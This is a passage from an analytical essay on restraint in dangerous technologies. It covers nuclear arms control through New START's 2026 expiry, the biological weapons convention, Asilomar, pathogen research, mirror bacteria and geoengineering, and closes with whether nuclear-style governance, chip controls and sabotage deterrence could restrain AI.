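| 1960 | 22,069 | ■■■■ | Moratorium on tests |
| 1963 | 33,977 | ■■■■■■■ | Limited test ban |
| 1970 | about 38,000 | ■■■■■■■■ | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect |
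| 1980 | about 55,000 | ■■■■■■■■■■■ | |
| 1986 | about 70,300 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | Peak |
| 2013 | more than 17,000 | ■■■ | |
| 2026 | about 12,187 | ■■ | New START expires |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that fear of catastrophe produces restraint. Between 1954, when Castle Bravo alarmed the world, and the test ban of 1963, the number of warheads grew about fifteenfold. Fear was at its height in those years, which saw the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the tooth survey and the Cuban missile crisis. That fear helped to end atmospheric tests, but governments kept building warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that governments have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 per cent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

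Brodie's reasoning did not call for arsenals this large, since a few thousand bombs would have been more than enough to destroy either country. But planners on both sides also wanted to destroy the other's weapons before they could be fired, so every new missile on one side became a new target for the other. Each armed service also wanted its own nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war could make a leader less willing to start one, but also more willing to pay for new warheads, because having too few seemed dangerous.

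The number of warheads is an imperfect measure of the danger. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014), but its total yield had peaked in 1960, when it still contained many very large bombs. After 1967 the world total rose mainly because the Soviet Union caught up with and then overtook the United States.

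The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986. Fear may have helped start the decline. In October 1983 President Reagan wrote in his diary that a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had left him "greatly depressed", and two years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had been at least as frightened in 1962, and the arsenals kept growing. The main difference in the late 1980s was that Gorbachev wanted to end the rivalry. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

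### What the treaties capped

The American and Soviet governments began to limit their long-range, or strategic, weapons in 1972. Their agreements mostly capped the numbers of missiles and bombers, because satellite images can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are inside it.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen at about the existing number | Bombers and the number of warheads |
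| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads a side | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads a side | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |

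SALT I froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so the number of American strategic warheads still roughly doubled during the 1970s as both countries learned to put several on one missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, restricted defences against missiles. This fitted Brodie's logic, because a country that cannot protect itself from retaliation has good reason not to attack. The United States left that treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

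The later agreements reduced the number of weapons ready for use, and START and New START let each side inspect the other's bases. But Kristensen and Norris note that arms control agreements had never required anyone to destroy a warhead. A government could meet the limit by moving warheads from missiles into storage. The 1,550 warheads that New START allowed the United States are less than a third of the 5,042 it still owns, including those waiting to be dismantled.

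### The end of New START and the Shenzhen declaration

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already stopped sending data and suspended inspections during the war in Ukraine, although by American estimates it had not gone far above the limits (CBS News, *Arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons to expire*). In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a better one (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

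No treaty has replaced it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. American negotiators want an agreement that covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first.

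The long decline in warheads may be ending. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) shows that the world total fell from 12,241 to 12,187 in the year to January 2026, while the number available to armed forces rose from 9,614 to 9,745. The total fell only because the United States and Russia were still dismantling old warheads. China has about 620 and is adding warheads faster than any other country.

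On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Trump said their countries were "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons", and Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, and only the last is about nuclear weapons. In that point, the three leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's formula and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

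Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) confirms this wording and adds that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The declaration was also weaker than a promise the same three countries made with Britain and France in January 2022. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the earlier statement used the same formula but also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Seven weeks after that statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats.

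The formula commits nobody to anything specific. Both supporters of deterrence and people who think any use would be wrong can sign it, the former because it gives a reason to keep the weapons that make war unwinnable. About two years after the 1985 declaration, the American and Soviet governments signed the INF Treaty. In early December 2026, there were still no negotiations between any of the three governments.

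Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests a smaller step that would not need a treaty. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two did. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 in the last figures they exchanged, from September 2022, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492. No country would have to make cuts, and satellites could do most of the counting, so China would not have to admit inspectors. Like SALT I, the promise would not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Lewis expects it only to gain time for talks before the United States and Russia start to build more, not to stop China's arsenal from approaching the size of theirs.

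## Restraint in biology and other technologies

Satellites could do most of the counting under Lewis's proposal because missile silos and bomber bases are large and distinctive. Most other dangerous technologies are harder to watch. A vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory can use the same tanks, and a single laboratory can run an experiment that endangers people on other continents.

The nuclear record suggests five questions to ask about any technology that people want to restrain. In each case a "yes" makes restraint easier.

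1. Did people fear a catastrophe? Fear brought nuclear weapons to the attention of leaders and the public, though it also helped to fill the arsenals.
2. Could others detect a breach? The 1963 test ban needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a large explosion in the air.
3. Did the technology need a scarce input? Controls on uranium and plutonium worked better than secrecy.
4. Were the actors few? Only a handful of governments could build a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.
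5. Was the civilian profit small? The bomb had no peaceful market, although reactors did.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined the second and fifth questions together, asking how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A treaty needs inspectors if the uses look alike, but if the technology is also widespread, inspectors will see military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments refuse to admit them.

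Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies by how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones and how closely each technology is tied to the rest of the economy. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart from the outside, but they are separate from the rest of the economy, so a government can open them to inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft. The worst combination is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and closely tied to the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", and it includes cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites and modern biotechnology. When American and Soviet diplomats discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet side wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Americans struggled to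 find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

Vaynman and Volpe knew how each negotiation had ended when they classified the technologies, which may make their theory fit the cases better than it should. The theory also covers only agreements between governments. In biology, restraint has also come from a government giving up a weapon on its own and from scientists stopping their own experiments.

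### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its work to defence. He explained that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). This is close to the catastrophe claim about the hydrogen bomb, and here it accompanied a decision to give up the weapons.

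The United States also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying privately that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it didn't need germs as a deterrent. Government advisers added that biological weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, and that the United States would only encourage those countries by perfecting the weapons. The hydrogen bomb thus contributed to restraint in biology partly by making biological weapons unnecessary for the United States.

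The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, whose use the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, members may keep germs and toxins if they can justify the types and quantities for peaceful purposes, so the same culture of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons plant.

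The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council has never ordered one. In 2022 Russia asked it to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, and the Council rejected the request.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, broke it from the beginning. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders had run a germ weapons programme since about 1928 and began a much more ambitious one in about 1972. The later programme used the new techniques of genetic engineering to make microbes better suited to war than natural ones. Some of the pressure for it came from biologists, who appealed to the military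 to get modern genetics into the country's laboratories because Soviet biology had fallen far behind.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet programme. The non-military sites worked under the cover of health, farming and science agencies and Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Other governments learned the full size of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Zilinskas writes that later Russian officials have since denied it again.

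American aircraft had detected the first Soviet nuclear test within a week, but the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades. Nixon's example did not restrain Moscow either, just as Strauss and Acheson had predicted that American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a secret campaign of the late 1960s in which the United States led the Soviet Union to believe it had a hidden germ weapons programme. That mistake may have made matters worse by strengthening an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped their own programme.

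Between 1995 and 2001, diplomats tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not improve compliance and could harm American security and commercial interests. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same two difficulties. Any country with a developed drug industry could make biological weapons, so inspectors would have to visit many companies and would still struggle to recognise a violation.

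A new working group has been looking for a compromise since 2023. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the August talks, reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90 per cent of the text by the second day. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that members disagree about export controls on biological materials. The group is due to hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026 and report to a review conference in 2027.

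The convention has still been of some use. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and credits the treaty with a major part in this. The weapons' drawbacks probably helped too. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried and failed to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s before turning to nerve gas. Nobody can say how many governments went without biological weapons because of the treaty and how many did not want them anyway.

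### Asilomar

While Soviet officials were planning to use genetic engineering for weapons, the American biologists who had invented it worried about accidents. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms, and many laboratories could soon make this "recombinant DNA".

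In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. Szilard had sought a similar agreement from physicists in 1939, but a single refusal in Paris ended the effort. The biologists were asking for a delay of only months, and they were not racing an enemy in a coming war.

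About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with a rule that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment had to be, and they deferred a few experiments. Containment included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, in the form of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

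The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made these ideas binding conditions for its grants in 1976. Experience then suggested that the fears had been exaggerated, and the institutes gradually relaxed the rules from 1979. By the early 1980s most of the experiments needed no special approval. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

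Asilomar is the best example of restraint that people could correct. The scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, collected evidence, and loosened the rules when the evidence was reassuring. They could do this partly because they could study the danger on a small scale. A laboratory could test, without risking an epidemic, whether weakened bacteria survived outside, but nobody can run a small trial of a nuclear war. The participants also gave up little by pausing, since they expected to return to their experiments and, in some cases, to make fortunes from them.

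Critics of the Asilomar conference object that the people who wanted to do the research also wrote the rules. The organisers kept ethics and biological warfare off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. Some citizens wanted a larger say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. A panel of local residents studied the question and let the work go ahead with extra precautions.

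### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The Asilomar precautions were mainly for experiments that might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, deliberately changed bird flu viruses so that they could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to find out whether it could evolve to do so, and which mutations public health officials should look for.

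An American advisory board first asked the two groups to leave the details out of their papers, then reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work that January, and it lasted a year. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples, the United States suspended funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017 and set up a review panel, which examined only a handful of projects.

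The participants could not agree even roughly on the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of accidentally starting a pandemic, and that the pandemic could kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher chance, that comes to at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that someone in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mainly because Fouchier assumed that each of his many safety measures would be effective and that any failures would be independent of one another.

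Past accidents are a reason to distrust the lower figure. According to Zilinskas, a Soviet weapons researcher unknowingly infected himself with plague in 1937 and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two more people. All three died. The flu virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer and released through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

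The covid-19 pandemic made the argument much more bitter, because some people suspect that it started with research in Wuhan, though the evidence is inconclusive. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to American funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China and some other countries, and a pause elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. They missed his 120-day deadline for writing it.

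Most of this restraint has worked through control of funding. Funders can impose it quickly because a few agencies pay for most of the research, but it does not bind companies or other governments. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a study of attempts to steer technology, argues that bans affect research more than they affect finished technologies. Researchers usually work in the open and depend on grants and a good reputation, while criminals and secret weapons programmes do not.

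### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some proteins, and a few biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules. It could have produced drugs that last longer in the body, because human enzymes do not fit mirror-image molecules and cannot easily break them down.

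In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists asked their colleagues, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, not to build a mirror bacterium. Adamala had been working towards mirror cells herself. They argued that the reversed molecular shape that makes mirror drugs attractive could also make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so the bacterium might grow in people, animals and plants without provoking much of a response. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It would find less to eat than an ordinary bacterium, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and its makers could equip it to digest others. If it spread through soil and oceans, nobody would know how to remove it.

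The 38 scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They proposed that nobody create one, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. They did not want to stop work on mirror molecules. Conferences in Paris and Manchester addressed the question in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

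This case closely resembles that of October 1949, because experts again advised against something they thought feasible but did not yet know how to make. Adamala and her colleagues had advantages over the General Advisory Committee. They could publish their reasoning, in a technical report of about 300 pages, and no government was known to want the organism, so a president would have had little reason to care whether the Russians could make it.

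The harder problem is deciding where to stop. The committee of 1949 could point to a test explosion as the key step, but a mirror bacterium would result from many small advances, most of them useful in themselves. The most disputed is a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins. It would make mirror drugs much cheaper, but it is also one of the largest missing parts of a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror cell is still far out of reach and that limits on mirror molecules would give up real medical benefits to avoid a remote danger.

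### Weather, radioactive dust and sunlight

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to try to prolong the rains and wash out enemy supply roads. After the press exposed the operation, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty, which opened for signature in 1977. It bans hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, but allows peaceful cloud seeding. Sandberg counts this among the more successful bans. The governments gave up very little, however, because, as he also notes, cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, and nobody has yet made weather into a useful weapon.

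Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American, British and Soviet officials all considered them in the 1940s and 1950s, and the US Army tested some in the Utah desert. All three governments dropped the idea. The material was difficult to handle, lost its strength in storage, and took up reactor time that could go to making plutonium. Governments that already had nuclear weapons also hardly needed radiological ones. Fear of catastrophe played little part. In 1979 Washington and Moscow jointly proposed a treaty to ban radiological weapons, but other countries never agreed to it, and the restraint has lasted for decades without one.

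Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate, for example by spraying particles high in the air to reflect sunlight. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes two university teams that cancelled small outdoor experiments. A British team cancelled its experiment in 2012 after protests by campaigners and a dispute over a patent application by some of the engineers. A Harvard team planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 that would have released no particles. It cancelled the flight within weeks of a letter from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe. Harrison thinks protest was probably decisive in the Swedish case and mattered less in the British one, though he spent only a few hours on each.

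No law forbade these experiments, and the informal ban has since weakened. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor trials, and Stardust, an American-Israeli company that wants to sell the technology to governments, raised 60 million dollars. Sunstein would point out that restraint also carries risks. A government that decides to cool the planet in an emergency will know less about the side effects because earlier experiments did not take place.

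### Relinquishment and its critics

The best-known general plea for restraint is *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, robots, and machines built atom by atom. He thought them worse than nuclear weapons because small groups might use them without rare materials or large facilities, and because they might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Verfassungsblog quotes his conclusion that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". Joy praised Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons as a model, although Yeltsin had by then admitted that the Soviet Union had continued its own program.

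Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made Joy's worry more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known in advance that this was impossible, and governments could hardly have banned sand and glass. On this view, the control of fissile material was partly good luck.

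Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a black ball, a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless societies have become much better at preventing individual crimes and solving problems that need worldwide cooperation. One remedy he examines is constant surveillance of everybody, though he does not recommend it outright because the same system could support a permanent tyranny. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because we would expect to have seen no black ball so far whether a few are possible or none are.

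Sandberg raises a similar concern after reviewing past bans, none of which was completely effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible and expensive plants, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places, when the rewards are large, or when many parties are involved.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) is more hopeful. It lists technologies that ordinary institutions have held back for decades without a world government or a police state, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because innovation depends on a few places with the right skills and money, while copying a finished design is far simpler.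 The Soviet hydrogen bomb partly supports this, since its designers benefited from knowing that such a bomb could work. But most of the pauses on the list are only about 50 years old, and the paper calls the biological weapons treaty a flawed example.

Matthijs Maas has collected the longest list, to support his argument that people forget the technologies nobody built. In Verfassungsblog, he includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals.

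One objection is that many of these projects were impractical. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed shielding so heavy that they could barely have done their job, and radioactive dust was a poor weapon. Some of Maas's other examples are not restraint in the sense used here. For example, weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it.

Maas replies that some abandoned projects could have worked, and this is true of the biological weapons Nixon gave up. In the 1960s American aircraft had sprayed live germs over the Pacific and infected monkeys far downwind, and the Soviet Union thought such weapons worth a huge investment. The reply also holds for blinding lasers, which were close to production when governments banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. It mostly fails for weather weapons and radioactive dust.

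A project can also be practical but not worth pursuing, as in many of the better examples of restraint. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had hydrogen bombs, and biologists can do without mirror bacteria because they have other ways to make drugs. A sixth question, how much people expect to lose by holding back, may therefore matter more than some of the other five. It is close to the last of Gardiner's conditions for acting on the worst case, and to what Lilienthal and Churchill disagreed about.

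A "yes" in the table favours restraint. Fear of catastrophe does little to explain why restraint succeeded in some cases and failed in others. It preceded both the Soviet germ programme and Asilomar, and played almost no part in the decision to abandon radioactive dust as a weapon. Ease of detection and scarcity of inputs distinguish nuclear weapons from biological ones much more clearly.

| Case | Catastrophe feared? | Breach detectable? | Scarce input? | Few actors? | Small civilian profit? | Result |
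|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Large tests yes, hidden plants partly | Yes | Yes | Bombs yes, reactors no | Nine arsenals, none used in war since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | No | No | Weapons yes, biotechnology no | Ban of 1972, with a vast secret breach |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, at first | No | Seven-month pause, then rules that scientists later relaxed |
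| Experiments on dangerous pathogens | Yes | Partly | No | Fairly few | Yes | Repeated pauses and disputed rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | Skills, for now | Yes | So far | Widely supported call not to build them |
| Weather as a weapon | By some | Partly | No | Yes | No | Ban of 1977 on a weak weapon |
| Radiological weapons | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weapons yes, isotopes no | Dropped without a treaty |
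| Geoengineering research | Yes | Large trials yes, small ones no | No | Yes | Until recently | University trials cancelled, new sponsors entering |

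## Whether the nuclear model fits artificial intelligence

Proposals to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) borrow heavily from nuclear history, although AI is in some ways more like biotechnology, which is also widely useful and hard to inspect. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that examine a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, and she excluded works about extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons. The studies address four problems.

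| Problem | Nuclear history they use | A typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | From the discovery of fission to the first plans for international control | Do not count on secrecy to keep rivals behind |
| Security between rival states | Deterrence and arms races | Rivals could deter each other by threatening sabotage |
| International institutions and treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency and arms control | Inspect computer chips rather than software |
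| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power plants | Make developers prove that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz found that the comparison is useful in three ways that do not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The concepts can help even where the technologies differ. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

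This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to the transfer claim, that fear of catastrophe could produce restraint again. If a nuclear policy counts as a model when it would work for AI and as a warning when it would not, the comparison will always look useful. Hatz's selection rules also favoured writers who expected to learn something from the comparison. Finding out whether nuclear restraint would work for AI requires examining the particular policies that people want to copy.

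### An international agency for AI

The best-known proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have called for one. According to AI Frontiers, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution and gave the atomic agency as an example. Supporters want such a body to set safety standards, do research, inspect developers and help countries share the benefits.

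Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that the technologies are too different. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil plants in countries without nuclear weapons, a task with no close equivalent in AI, and has never policed the arsenals of the nuclear powers. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and the most dangerous system may be a commercial product. An AI agency that copied the nuclear one faithfully would therefore inspect every country except those most likely to build something dangerous. A better precedent would be START and New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's bases despite their rivalry.

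Most of the studies in Hatz's review raise some of these doubts. They note that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that AI changes faster than international bodies do. Many therefore suggest combining features of several organisations, including those for civil aviation and climate science.

Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, would drop the nuclear model altogether. They prefer standards bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they want governments to update the institutions that already oversee medicines, loans and weapons. That would suit most uses of AI. But aviation became safe much as steam boilers did, because investigators studied one accident after another. The proposal therefore works only if society can recover from AI's worst failures and learn from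 them.

### Chips and uranium

Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to uranium and plutonium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips give governments a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects made by a concentrated industry. Nvidia dominates their design, one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, and that company depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier.

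O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes a bargain in which member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to countries that stay outside. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is open to the same complaint, that a club of advanced countries would be protecting its lead.

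A simple calculation shows why chips are attractive to regulators. Developers create a model by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations on a large body of data. The number of chips a training run needs is

N = C / (s × u × t),

where C is the total number of operations, s is the top speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run. Suppose a treaty forbade runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. Inspectors could find and count that many.

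Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a simple bomb needs, but the computing needed for a dangerous model can fall as methods improve. If better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, it would fall from 29,000 chips to about 1,100 in three years. A fixed limit on computing would then allow increasingly capable models, and a government would have to inspect smaller and smaller sites to keep the limit meaningful.

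Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are also easier to hide than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. It also expects Chinese companies to learn to make equivalent chips eventually, partly because export controls give them a strong reason to do so.

The comparison fails once a model is finished, because anyone who has its weights, the numbers it acquires during training, has the model. A thief can copy weights like any other file, and some companies publish theirs. When Abdul Qadeer Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, Pakistan still had to build the plants and make the uranium. A country that copies a model's weights can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues recognise that this kind of copying has no direct nuclear parallel and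 could undermine controls based on hardware.

Chip controls can still be useful. Horowitz and Kahn accept that they can delay competitors, and nuclear export controls also worked mostly by giving diplomacy more time. Chip controls would need similar diplomacy to follow them, and would probably allow less time for it.

### Verification

Two governments that agreed to limit AI would each want to know whether the other was cheating. Satellites can show a large data centre, as they can a missile silo, but they cannot show what its chips are calculating. A limit on what models may do would be harder still to check, since the same software may serve a hospital or an army. AI belongs with biotechnology in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where governments find it hardest to agree on inspection.

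Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification that Hatz summarises, he argued that the problem could become no harder than the ones nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. Governments would need to concentrate on what they can check, above all the chips, and prepare the technical methods and institutional precedents early. The history of nuclear inspection supports starting early. The atomic agency won wider powers in 1997, after missing Iraq's secret programme, but it already had inspectors, laboratories and decades of practice to build on.

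Baker's conclusion is conditional, and the technical methods are the harder part. Inspectors would have to show, without learning a company's commercial secrets or its government's military secrets, that the company had not trained a forbidden model. Hickey, whose work Hatz also reviews, draws on the INF Treaty to argue that developers should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors would need to see less.

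Another AI Frontiers article argues that a slowdown need not wait for new technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would make cheating much harder, but both governments usually refuse this kind of access, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and the United States did over biological laboratories in 2001.

### Deterrence by sabotage

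Governments that will not admit inspectors might still restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. They were concerned that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, might dominate all the others. They argued that rivals who saw a country attempting this would sabotage the project, for instance by a cyberattack on the training run or an attack on the data centre. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing for sole control. They call this condition "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

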